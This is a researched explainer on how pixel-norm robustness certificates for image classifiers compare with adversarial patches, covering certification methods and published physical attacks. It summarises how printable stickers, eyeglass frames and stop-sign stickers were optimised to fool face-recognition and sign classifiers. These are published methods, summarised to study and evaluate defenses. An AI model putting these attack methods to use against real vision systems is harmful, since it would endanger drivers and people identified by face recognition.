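# Adversarial patches and physical adversarial objects as a test of pixel-norm robustness certificates

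## What a pixel-norm certificate promises and what a patch attacker does

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "banana" or "stop sign". Small, carefully computed changes to the picture, often too slight for a person to notice, can make it return a wrong label. Researchers call the altered pictures adversarial examples. In its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces an effective method for finding such changes to two groups working independently in 2013. Many early defenses stopped the attacks known at the time but then failed against stronger ones, so some researchers turned to proofs. A pixel-norm certificate is a proof that no change below a stated size alters the label of one given picture.

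But an attacker need not keep the change small. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) printed a sticker that made a network output "toaster" for a photograph of a table with a banana on it. They pointed out that many systems run with nobody checking each input, and that a person who did see the sticker might take it for art. Such a sticker is called an adversarial patch, and they warned that defenses built for small changes might not work against it. Whether a certificate helps depends on which changes it covers and which changes the attacker can make.

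### Pictures as lists of numbers

To a computer, a grey picture is a list of numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white), one for each pixel. A color picture has three numbers per pixel, so a 224 by 224 picture, a common size for ImageNet test photographs, is a list of 150,528 numbers. Image files store brightness in steps from 0 to 255, so papers often write a small change as a fraction such as 8/255. A classifier is a function f that maps the list to a label. A neural network classifier computes a score for every label and returns the label with the highest score.

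Suppose an attacker changes a picture x of four grey pixels, (0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9), into x' = (0.5, 0.5, 0.1, 0.9). The change is x' − x = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0). Four common measures of its size are known as Lp norms, although L0 is not strictly a norm. The last column gives the sizes of a different change to the same picture, which moves all four pixels by 0.25.

| Norm | What it measures | (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) | (0.25, 0.25, −0.25, −0.25) |
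|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | how many numbers changed | 2 | 4 |
| L1 | the sum of the changes, ignoring sign | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| L2 | the square root of the sum of the squared changes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L∞ | the largest single change | 0.4 | 0.25 |

The two changes are equally large in L2. The concentrated one is larger in L∞, and the spread-out one is larger in L0 and L1. These differences are much larger on a real picture, where a change with an L2 size of 1.0 can alter one pixel by all 255 steps, a hundred pixels by 25 steps each, or a thousand by 8.

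### The certificate as a formula

A pixel-norm certificate for a picture x is a proof of the following statement, where ‖x' − x‖p is the size of the change in the chosen norm and ε is some fixed number:

f(x') = f(x) for every x' with ‖x' − x‖p ≤ ε

A pixel-norm certificate is a proof that the classifier gives every picture within distance ε of x the same label as x. The largest ε for which the proof succeeds is the certified radius of x. The radius varies from picture to picture, and for some pictures the proof fails altogether.

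The certificate covers every picture within the distance, including those that no known attack would find. But Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that people easily read too much into it. It guarantees that the label stays the same, not that the label is correct, so a picture that an attacker has already altered can have a valid certificate for its wrong label. This does little harm in published experiments, because the researchers know the true labels and count only the correct ones, but a camera in use has no true labels to compare with.

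A certificate in one norm implies a certificate in another, but usually a much weaker one. An L2 certificate of radius ε guarantees an L∞ radius of only ε divided by the square root of the number of color values in the image. For a 224 by 224 color image, that square root is about 388, so an L2 radius of 1.0 becomes an L∞ radius of roughly 0.0026, or two thirds of one brightness step.

### Two ways to obtain a certificate

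There are too many pictures within the distance to check one by one, and computing the worst case exactly is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that stays fast as networks grow. The verifier (the program that looks for the proof) can compute bounds instead. It starts from the range of values each pixel may take and works out, for each layer of the network, a range that is certain to contain the layer's outputs. It then checks whether the right label's lowest possible score is higher than every other label's highest possible score.

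The ranges are always safe but may be far too wide. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) explains that the simplest version discards the relations between a layer's outputs, and that on deep networks the ranges often become too wide to prove anything. Researchers therefore train networks specifically to make the bounds tight, which lowers their accuracy on ordinary pictures. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) retuned the leading methods of this type with several hundred trials per benchmark. They found real gains at small radii but very little progress at larger ones since the approach began. "Larger" here meant an L∞ radius of 8/255, about three percent of the distance from black to white, on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels.

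The other way to get a certificate is randomized smoothing, which uses only the network's outputs. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the method its standard form. It makes many copies of the picture, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy, runs the network on all of them, and returns the most common label. This vote is a new classifier, and the certificate applies to it rather than to the original network.

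Suppose the winning label comes up with probability pA and the runner-up with probability pB. Then no change with an L2 size below R can alter the outcome of the vote, where

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(pA) and Φ⁻¹(pB) are about 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. A certificate with this radius covers a change of 0.6 to a single pixel value, or of 0.006 to each of ten thousand pixel values.

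The reasoning behind the formula is easiest to follow with two labels. Changing the picture by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it, and the winning label may lose votes. Cohen and Kolter's group showed that, among all classifiers that give this label a share pA before the move, the label loses the most votes when the border between the two labels is a plane at right angles to δ. For that classifier, the share after the move is Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA). They also proved that the vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because for any change larger than R there is some classifier with the same shares whose vote flips.

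Nobody can compute the shares exactly, so the method estimates them from a sample, and the certificate holds only with high probability (99.9 percent in the original experiments). The sampling also limits the radius. Even if every copy gets the same label, certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 100,000 copies. More noise raises the limit but obscures the picture. On ImageNet in 2019, the smoothed classifier got 67 percent of unaltered pictures right at σ = 0.25 and 44 percent at σ = 1. *RRISE* (2026) gives a figure of more than 1,500 hours of graphics-processor time for certifying 50,000 ImageNet pictures this way.

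A third family of methods builds networks whose scores provably cannot change faster than a set rate as the picture changes. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), these networks and randomized smoothing currently give the best results for L2.

### The patch attacker

A threat model is the exact set of changes that an attacker is assumed to be able to make. For patches, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, write it as

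x' = r·z + (1 − r)·x

where the multiplication goes pixel by pixel. The list r marks the patch, with a 1 for every pixel inside it and a 0 for every pixel outside. Where r is 0, the picture keeps its original value. Where r is 1, the value comes from z, and the attacker may choose z freely between black and white.

In the four-pixel picture, let the patch be the last two pixels, so r = (0, 0, 1, 1). The attacker paints the third pixel white and the fourth black, which gives x' = (0.2, 0.5, 1, 0). The L∞ size of this change is 0.9, close to the largest possible.

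The formula does restrict the region, which is usually one square of known size that the attacker may put anywhere. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) uses a typical setting, a square with 2.4 percent of the pixels, or 5 by 5 on a 32 by 32 image. Such a square fits in 28 × 28 = 784 positions. A patch certificate is a proof that the label stays the same for every one of those positions and every possible z.

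*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) treats pixel-norm and patch certificates as one problem, in which a verifier must show that the label is constant over a set of pictures. Only the set differs, and for L∞ neither set contains the other. Brightening the whole picture by 0.01 is a tiny change in L∞, but a patch attacker can't do it. The patch attacker can easily turn one white pixel black, which is outside every L∞ certificate with a radius below 1. L0 is the norm closest to the patch model, since a patch of k pixels changes at most k pixels. A certificate for any k pixels, scattered or not, would cover the patch too, though it would also cover changes the patch attacker can't make. The size of real patches in the other norms has to be measured.

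The two threat models also make different assumptions about what constrains an attacker. Lp bounds reflect the idea that the change should escape notice, and they make attacks and proofs convenient to compute. The patch model assumes an attacker with a sticker or paint who can alter only the object, and so only part of the frame, but has no reason to be subtle there. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) argue that the norm-bounded model is a poor match for likely physical threats. The patch model is also an idealization. They pasted their stickers onto digital images and did not model printing or changes of viewpoint, which makes the simulated attacker somewhat stronger than one who has to get a real sticker to work.

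### Certified accuracy and attacked accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that a model gets right. The ideal measure of robustness is the share it still gets right under the worst change the threat model allows. Finding that share exactly almost always takes too much computation, so researchers bound it from above and below.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because the proof may fail on an image that is safe. Attacked accuracy is the share that the model still classifies correctly after a particular attack. It is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might cause more errors.

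Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) measured all three on the same networks in *CTBENCH*. The figures below are for L∞ changes of up to 2/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color pictures in ten classes.

| Training method | Clean | Certified | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (on attacked pictures) | 88.67% | about 0% | 72.41% |
| Interval bounds only | 67.49% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
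| Mixture of the two (MTL-IBP) | 78.82% | 64.41% | 67.69% |

For the mixture, the true figure is between 64.41 and 67.69 percent. For the adversarially trained network, it could be almost anything up to 72.41 percent. The "about 0" means that the verifier finished no proof within 1,000 seconds for any of the first ten pictures. This isn't evidence that the network is fragile, and it may well be the most robust of the three, though that is unproven.

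How much an upper bound can mislead depends on the attack, particularly on what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses full knowledge of the model, including any defense built into it. A transfer attack is computed on one model and used on another whose workings the attacker doesn't know, as when Brown's team made a patch with four networks and tried it on a fifth. Chiang and Ni's group tested a defense that dims the parts of a picture where brightness changes sharply, as it tends to do inside a patch. Against patches of 42 by 42 pixels, placed only in the corners, accuracy under attack on ImageNet was 78 percent when the attacker ignored the dimming step and 14 percent when the attacker included it in the calculation.

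No attacker who stays within the threat model can lower a certified figure, however much that attacker knows, because the proof covers every such attacker. But the change made by a sticker on a road sign need not stay within the certificate's L2 or L∞ limit, and neither must the changes caused by rain, glare or a bent sign. Even a true certificate therefore leaves open how much of what can go wrong in front of a camera it covers.

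## How large a patch is when measured in each pixel norm

A square patch of 32 by 32 pixels on a color picture of 224 by 224 covers 1,024 of the 50,176 pixels, or about 2 percent. Each pixel has three color values, so the patch covers 3,072 of the picture's 150,528 numbers. This is very large in two of the norms that certificates use, though most people would call the patch a small sticker.

No value can change by more than 1, from black to white or back. Changing all 3,072 values under the patch by 1 gives an L2 size of √3072, or about 55. This is possible only if every value under the patch starts at one extreme or the other, which is rare in photographs. A root-mean-square change of 0.3 gives an L2 size of about 17. But on any picture, an attacker can make a patch with an L∞ size of at least 0.5 and an L2 size of at least 27.7, because every value is at least 0.5 away from either black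 or white.

The table compares the patch with a faint change to the whole picture that moves every color value by 8/255, a common L∞ budget in attack experiments. L0 here counts changed pixels, so a pixel counts once even if all three of its color values change.

| Norm | Patch, largest possible | Patch, every value changed by 0.3 | Whole picture, every value changed by 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 1 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
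| L2 | 55 | 17 | 12 |
| L1 | 3,072 | 922 | 4,722 |
| L0 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 50,176 |

The patch is the larger change in L∞ and L2, and the faint change is larger in L1 and L0.

### What current certificates reach

The largest certified L2 radii on ImageNet come from randomized smoothing. They have grown since 2019 because classifiers now label noisy images more accurately. In many recent versions, a diffusion model, which is trained to remove noise, first cleans each noisy copy of the image, and an ordinary classifier then labels it. The two networks together count as one classifier, so the proof by Cohen and Kolter's group applies unchanged.

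The cleaned copy can end up some distance from the original. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, 2025) therefore trained the classifier on noise chosen to make the cleaning errors as harmful as possible. Lei, Berner and colleagues (*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, 2025) dropped the separate cleaning step and trained a single network to represent noisy and clean versions of a picture similarly. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet.

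| Method | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original smoothing (2019) | 37% | 19% | 15% |
| Lei and colleagues (2025) | 51.2% | 32.6% | 25% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues (2025) | 64% | 40% | 38% |

The last row uses only 100 test pictures, so its figures could each be off by about nine points. The two groups also started from different classifiers, and for the same earlier diffusion method at radius 1, one reports 41.4 percent and the other 54 percent. The trend since 2019 is still clear despite these differences.

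Hedayatnia and colleagues still certify 29 percent of pictures at radius 3. A change of size 3 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of the example patch moves each value by about 14 of the 255 brightness steps, which is a light tint. The same size of change could instead completely rewrite three pixels, since nine values that each change by 1 have an L2 size of √9 = 3. Patches of size 17 or 55 are far outside this radius.

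Better classifiers alone won't close this gap, because with 100,000 noisy copies the certified radius is at most about 4σ. A radius of 17 would need noise with σ above 4, but pixel values run only from 0 to 1, and the two 2025 methods used σ of at most 1. Using more copies would hardly help, since a radius of 8σ would take about 10¹⁶ of them.

Networks with a limited rate of change don't have this ceiling, and their certificates hold with certainty rather than with high probability. If a network's scores can change at most K times as fast as its input, the certified radius is the winning label's margin (suitably defined) divided by K. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built such networks with one to two billion parameters in *LipNeXt*, compared with under a hundred million for earlier ones on ImageNet. Certified accuracy at radius 1 rose from 14.2 to 22.4 percent. When trained for that radius,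 the larger network classifies only 41 percent of unaltered pictures correctly, so it is well behind smoothing at the same radius.

Certified L∞ radii are also much smaller than the change a patch can make. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* credits earlier work with showing that L2 certificates from smoothing give state-of-the-art L∞ results when converted by the inequality between the norms. Dividing an L2 radius of 3 by 388 gives an L∞ radius of 0.0077, or two brightness steps. Reaching the common L∞ budget of 8/255 would require an L2 radius of 12. Methods based on bounds certify some images at 8/255 directly, but those images are 32 by 32 pixels. A patch can change a pixel value by 32 times the 8/255 budget.

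### Neither set contains the other

In L2, as in L∞, the set of certified pictures and the set of patched pictures each include some that the other lacks. Two changes to a picture show this for any radius ε below 27.7.

One possible change moves every value in the picture by ε/388, in whichever direction keeps it between black and white. Its L2 size is exactly ε, so a certificate of radius ε covers it. This change alters all 50,176 pixels, so no 32 by 32 patch can produce it. Another change pushes every value under such a patch to whichever extreme is farther away. An attacker can do this on any picture, and the L2 size is at least 27.7, so the certificate does not cover it.

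The two sets overlap in faint patches, such as the light tint above. Nearly all stickers fall outside what a pixel-norm certificate covers, but this doesn't prove that a sticker will fool a model with such a certificate. How these models perform against stickers has to be tested by experiment.

### Why a larger radius does not help

The first half of the argument holds for every radius, but the second half fails once the radius is large enough. An L2 radius of 55.5 or an L∞ radius of 1 would include every possible 32 by 32 patch. The obvious remedy is to ask for larger radii.

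An L∞ certificate can't usefully have a radius large enough to cover every patch. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a patch can change a value by as much as 1. A radius of 1 includes every possible picture, so a classifier with that certificate for even one photograph gives everything the same label. Even two pictures with different labels can't both have a certified radius of 0.5. Suppose a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a dog both did. Their value-by-value average lies within 0.5 of each, so the classifier would have to label it both "cat" and "dog".

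An L2 radius of 55 leaves more room, since two pictures of this size can be as far as 388 apart. But it also includes changes that a classifier ought to notice. Suppose a bird fills 100 by 100 pixels of a photograph of the sky, and someone paints it out by changing each of its 30,000 values by 0.3. The L2 size of the edit is 0.3 × √30,000, or about 52. An accurate model has to stop answering "bird" now that the picture shows an empty sky, but a certificate of radius 55 proves that the model will still give that answer.

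Lowering the radius to 17, which is enough for the milder patch, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Someone could still paint out an object of 32 by 32 pixels, or a larger one that differs less from its background. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows two real cases on ImageNet photographs. A change of L2 size 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, and one of size 22 replaces a hermit crab with a strawberry. Random noise of the same size is barely visible.

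Tramèr and colleagues also turned this into an attack. They looked for changes within the allowed distance that alter what the picture shows while the model's answer stays the same. This is the opposite of an ordinary adversarial example, which changes the model's answer while the picture still shows the same thing. They used MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of handwritten digits. For each of 100 digits, a program found a training example of another digit, rotated or shifted it slightly to bring it as close as possible, and used it to alter the original within the allowed distance. One member of the team also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the same limit. Forty people then labeled the results. An alteration counted as a success if at least 70 percent of them agreed on a new digit.

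With an L∞ budget of 0.4, the program succeeded on 37 percent of its digits and the human editor on 88 percent. The team then tested the altered digits on a model with a published proof of 87 percent accuracy at that radius. On the program's 100 pictures, the model gave the original label 96 percent of the time but agreed with people on only 63 percent. On the handmade pictures, it agreed with them on 12 percent. The proof was mathematically correct, but it guaranteed the original label, which was wrong once the alteration had changed the digit people saw.

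Training for robustness made this failure more common. In their successful few-pixel attacks, Tramèr and colleagues altered about 26 of a digit's 784 pixels on average. An undefended network agreed with people on 80 percent of the altered images, while a network designed to resist few-pixel changes agreed on 38 percent. Networks trained against larger L∞ changes also did worse than those trained against smaller ones, and even networks trained against changes below 0.1 did worse than an undefended network. Adding slightly rotated and shifted digits to the training data helped, but networks trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended one.

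MNIST is a special case because its digits are almost pure black and white. Two different digits therefore lie nearly 1 apart in L∞, which leaves room for radii as large as 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that certified radii on ImageNet are so small that the problem seldom arises yet. A better distance would also be hard to find. They prove that finding one that always puts pictures with the same true label nearer than pictures with different labels is as hard as classification itself, because anyone who had it could label a new picture by copying the label of its nearest known example.

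Patch certificates have a milder form of the same defect, because a patch can completely cover an object smaller than itself. But a 32 by 32 patch can't cover the 100 by 100 pixel bird, so it is reasonable to expect a model to keep recognizing it.

### Certificates for any set of pixels

An L0 certificate for any 1,024 pixels would cover the example patch, as well as several smaller stickers or a sticker of another shape, as long as they change no more than 1,024 pixels in total. But it must hold for far more sets of pixels than a certificate for one square patch. The square has 193² = 37,249 possible positions, while the number of ways to choose 1,024 pixels out of 50,176 has about 2,170 digits.

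An attacker who can scatter 1,024 pixels is also much more powerful, because they can change one in every 7 by 7 block of the picture and leave no larger region untouched. The square leaves 98 percent of the picture unchanged, mostly in large connected pieces.

Converting an L2 certificate guarantees robustness to only a few altered pixels. Completely rewriting r pixels can produce an L2 change of √(3r), so the certified L2 radius must be at least that large to cover them. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) applied this conversion to the 2019 smoothing method on ImageNet. The converted certificates covered 22.6 percent of pictures against one altered pixel, 8.8 percent against four and none against five. Five pixels require a radius of √15, about 3.87, but the noise and sample sizes in the tests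 allowed at most about 3.8.

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, found a method that suits L0 much better. They keep k randomly chosen pixels and blank out the rest, instead of adding noise to every pixel. A classifier trained on images blanked in this way then labels the result. The method repeats this 10,000 times with new random pixels and returns the most common label. To distinguish blank pixels from every real color, the method represents each pixel with six numbers: its red, green and blue values, and 1 minus each of them. A blank pixel is six zeros, which no real color can produce.

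The proof is short. Suppose that the attacker has altered ρ of the d pixels. A remnant that contains none of them is the same as it would have been without the attack, and so is its label. Only remnants that contain at least one altered pixel can change their vote, and their share of all possible remnants is

Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. No label's share of the vote can change by more than Δ. If the winning label has a share above ½ + Δ, it therefore keeps its majority whatever the attacker paints and wherever the altered pixels are.

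With d = 50,176 and k = 1,000, sixteen altered pixels give Δ ≈ 0.28, so the winning label needs about 78 percent of the vote. At 35 pixels Δ passes one half, and even a unanimous vote is not enough. Levine and Feizi tested 400 ImageNet pictures with these settings and classified 61 percent of them correctly. Half of the 400 had the right label and a certificate for at least 16 pixels. Among the correctly certified pictures, the median certificate was 33 pixels, one short of the maximum of 34. So the base classifier was already close to perfect on many pictures, and the formula limited the size of their certificates.

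Keeping fewer pixels raises that limit but gives the classifier less information. At k = 500, the median limit among correctly certified pictures was 63 pixels, enough to cover a square of at most 7 by 7, while accuracy fell to 52.75 percent. For the example patch, with ρ = 1,024, the formula requires Δ to be below one half, so k can be at most about 33. The classifier would have to label a photograph correctly from nearly every set of 33 scattered pixels out of its 50,176.

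Jia and colleagues derived a slightly larger certified radius for randomized ablation and proved it tight for a classifier that returns one label. For any larger number of altered pixels, some base classifier with the same vote shares would make the smoothed answer change or tie, so a better proof using only those shares can't extend the guarantee. With the improved analysis and better estimates of the vote shares, they certified 60.8 percent of ImageNet pictures against five altered pixels, up from 58.6 percent. This is a useful gain over a converted L2 certificate, which certified none, but the guarantee still covers only five pixels.

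Later work has mostly changed the scheme instead of the proof, and the gains are modest. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional Lp Threat Models* (2022) replaces the random choices with fixed ones. Its certificates are exact and take much less computation, but they are somewhat weaker than those from randomized ablation, particularly on ImageNet. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (2023) divides the input among many small models that vote, so changing one value can affect only one vote. In one comparison, its median certificate covered 3 altered values, compared with 1 for randomized ablation. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) improves on ablation at most radii, but these results are for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contain small grayscale images.

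Verifiers, which work on a given network without any voting, are limited by the number of pixel sets they must check. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) reduces that number by grouping the sets. The verifier picks larger pixel sets so that every small set the attacker might choose lies inside at least one of them. It then lets all the pixels in each larger set vary freely and tries to prove that the label holds. One successful proof can cover many small sets, but proofs are harder for larger sets, and finding a good collection of them takes a lot of time and memory. *FocusBranch* (2026) addresses the same problem with branch and bound, a search that splits the possibilities into groups and discards a whole group once a bound shows it is safe. Chiang and Ni's group avoided listing the sets by adapting interval bounds to scattered pixels.

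## How stickers and printed patches are made to work through a camera

The patch attacks described so far set pixel values directly. An attacker who prints a patch controls only the ink on the paper. The pixel values the camera records also depend on the printer, the light, the distance, the angle and the camera's noise. A pattern computed for one digital image usually loses its effect when it is printed and photographed.

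Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, attacked face recognition networks, which name the person in a photograph. When they could change any pixel of the face in the image file, every attempt succeeded, with an average change of only 1.7 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 255. But printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, about thirteen times the change that would have to survive the process.

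Changes in distance and angle can weaken an attack even when the printing is perfect. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, point out that a car's position relative to a sign keeps changing, and that an attacker can alter the sign but not the background. Most digital attacks also alter the background. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) adds that most pixel values in a real scene keep changing over time, even in the scene the attacker planned for.

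Faint changes to an image can survive being printed and photographed under easy conditions. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier experiment in which phone photographs of printed adversarial images still fooled a classifier. The photographs were taken nearly head-on, and software used printed markers to straighten and crop each one before classification. Other early work found that small changes in viewpoint often undid an attack.

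### Averaging over many views

The remedy that Athalye's team proposed is called expectation over transformation. The attacker looks for a pattern that works on average over many simulated views, instead of one that works in a single picture:

maximize over x':  E_t[ log P(y | t(x')) ] − λ · E_t[ d(t(x'), t(x)) ]

Here x is the original picture, x' is the altered one, and t is a simulated view drawn at random from a range the attacker chooses. P(y | t(x')) is the probability the network gives the attacker's chosen label y for that view, and E_t is the average over views. The function d measures how different the two pictures look, and λ sets the weight of that difference, so the second term discourages conspicuous changes. The logarithm gives heavy weight to views in which the pattern fails. A view where y has a probability of 0.01 contributes −4.6 to the average, while one where it has 0.9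 contributes −0.1.

A program can't average over every possible view, so it draws a few at random at each step. For each view, it calculates how a slight change to each color value in the pattern would affect the target label's probability, then adjusts the pattern in the direction that raises that probability most on average. This calculation uses the network's internal workings, so the basic method is a white-box attack.

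Athalye and colleagues tested the expectation-over-transformation attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and Inception-v3, a standard network of the time. They picked a random target label for each photograph. The simulated views rotated the picture by up to 22.5 degrees in either direction, rescaled and shifted it, changed its brightness slightly and added noise. Over 1,000 fresh views of each altered picture, the network returned the target label 96.4 percent of the time and the right label 0.9 percent of the time. It returned the right label for 70 percent of such views of the unaltered photographs.

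These pictures were never printed, but the team also 3D-printed solid objects with patterns optimized in simulation, and these fooled the network in most photographs. This result is evidence against the conclusion in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* that attackers must optimize their patches in the physical scene to be sure of success. Simulation is sometimes enough, though optimizing in the scene may well make a patch more reliable.

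The method does not guarantee that a sticker will work from any particular view, but an attacker hardly needs that guarantee. A sticker that works in four frames out of five may be enough, even though a defender wants the right label every time.

Athalye's team also found that an attack generally needs a larger change to the picture to work across a wider range of views. This helps explain why physical attacks tend to fall outside pixel-norm certificates. The certificates cover faint changes, which printing, distance and blur destroy most easily.

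### Ink and fine detail

For a sticker, the attacker typically minimizes a sum like this one:

E_t[ loss(t(x, r), y) ] + a · TV(r) + b · NPS(r)

Here r is the printed pattern, and t(x, r) is a view of the scene x with the pattern in place. The loss is high when the network gives label y a low probability, so the first term again favors patterns that work on average. The other two terms are penalties weighted by a and b. Sharif and colleagues used both penalties a year before expectation over transformation was named, averaging over real photographs of the person wearing the pattern.

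TV stands for total variation and measures fine detail. It compares each pixel with the one below it and the one to its right:

TV(r) = Σ √( (r(i,j) − r(i+1,j))² + (r(i,j) − r(i,j+1))² )

A 32-by-32-pixel greyscale patch has a total variation of about 1,400 if it is a checkerboard of single black and white pixels, but only 32 if its left half is black and its right half is white. From a distance, a camera blurs the checkerboard into grey but still records the black and white halves of the other patch.

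NPS is the non-printability score. For a pixel of color c it is

NPS(c) = Π |c − p|, multiplied over all colors p that the printer can produce

and the score of a pattern is the sum over its pixels. If c is itself a printable color, one factor is zero and so is the whole product. Sharif's team printed a palette, photographed it, and picked 30 colors to represent what the printer could do. They also corrected for inaccurate inks by replacing each color with the one whose print came out closest to it. Athalye's team instead treated color error as one more random change in the simulated views, which suits a printer whose errors vary from one print to the next.

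### Eyeglass frames

Sharif's team put their patterns on the front of eyeglass frames. The frames cover about 6.5 percent of a 224 by 224 face image, or roughly 3,260 pixels, about three times as many as the 32 by 32 patch measured earlier. The team ran white-box attacks on two versions of a published 39-layer face recognition network, one adapted to recognize 10 people and the other 143. Both versions could recognize the three team members who wore the frames.

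Each test used 30 to 50 photographs of one wearer, taken at a fixed distance in a room without outside windows, with slight changes of pose. In the table, "dodging" means that the network returned any wrong name, and "impersonation" means that it returned the name of a particular person the team had picked at random.

| Network | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation with a confidence limit |
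|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 100% | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 people | B | 97.22% | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 people | C (larger frames) | 80.00% | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 people | A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | B | 100% | 16.22% | 0% |
| 143 people | C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The standard frames never let wearer C dodge the smaller network, so he needed frames covering 10 percent of the picture. He was the only one of the ten people who wore glasses in the training pictures, and the team suspected that the network had learned to associate glasses with him. The last column counts only answers above a confidence of 0.85 or 0.90, a threshold that an operator might set to reject doubtful matches. The threshold stops some impersonations but also rejects about 8 percent of genuine matches.

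The team also attacked Face++, a commercial service whose workings they didn't know, by submitting pictures and using its responses. All four impersonations they tried succeeded, after an average of between 25 and 134 queries. But the frames existed only in the image files, so the experiment doesn't show that printed frames would have fooled the service.

### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt's team worked with road signs, where the attacker controls neither the light nor the camera's position. They attacked two small classifiers they had built themselves and knew completely. LISA-CNN has four layers and correctly classifies 91 percent of its test pictures of American signs. GTSRB-CNN, trained mostly on German signs, gets 95.7 percent right.

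Their objective includes the printability score and a penalty on the overall size of the change. They averaged over real photographs of signs as well as simulated views, because they expected simulation alone to miss some physical effects. In one version of the attack, they printed a poster of a complete, subtly altered stop sign. In the others, they put stickers on a real sign, using either imitation graffiti or black and white blocks. They do not state what share of the sign the stickers covered.

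In the table, an attack succeeds only if the network reads the sign as the particular speed limit that the attacker chose.

| Change to the sign | Network | Still photographs | Frames from a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti-like stickers | LISA-CNN | 66.67% | not reported |
| Black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

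Each figure for still photographs comes from just 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. The graffiti-like stickers failed to produce the target label in five of them, all within 10 feet, and in four of those five the network still classified the sign as "stop". Some successes were narrow, such as the one from 5 feet away and 45 degrees to the side, where LISA-CNN gave the false speed limit a probability of 0.37 and "stop" 0.31. For the drive-by test, the team fixed a smartphone to a car, drove toward the sign from about 250 feet away at up to 20 miles per hour, and classified every tenth frame.

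The team cropped each picture by hand before classifying it, so that it matched the pictures used to compute the attack. When the crops were partly random, the success rate of the black and white stickers fell to 70 percent on LISA-CNN and 60 percent on GTSRB-CNN. The networks still gave some wrong label in 90 and 100 percent of cases, respectively, which could be just as dangerous on a road.

The exact arrangement of the stickers matters a lot. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) reused the published sticker positions in digital tests, with little success. Its stronger version combined the method with another attack and allowed other colors.

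Eykholt and colleagues also tried their method on Inception-v3, a much larger network than the sign classifiers. The network classified a microwave oven with a single sticker on it as a phone in 9 of 10 positions.

### A patch for any scene

The frames suit one wearer and the stickers suit one kind of sign. The patch that Brown and colleagues made works in any scene, because they averaged over scenes as well as views:

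maximize over p:  E_{x,t,l}[ log P(y | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

The operation A applies the rotation and scaling given by t to the patch p, then pastes it into photograph x at location l. Since x, t and l are all random, the attacker doesn't need to know where anyone will use the patch. One person could compute the patch, and others could download and print it.

The team attacked five ImageNet networks, including Inception-v3 and ResNet-50. For each patch size, they pasted the patch at random places in 400 randomly chosen test photographs. They tested it on the networks used to make it and on one they had left out. The patches worked far better than a same-sized picture of a real toaster. But a patch meant to work in any scene and position has to be much larger than a change computed for a single photograph. In Wu and colleagues' digital tests on face recognition, such patches became quite effective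 once they covered about 10 percent of the picture, or a square about 71 pixels wide in a 224 by 224 image.

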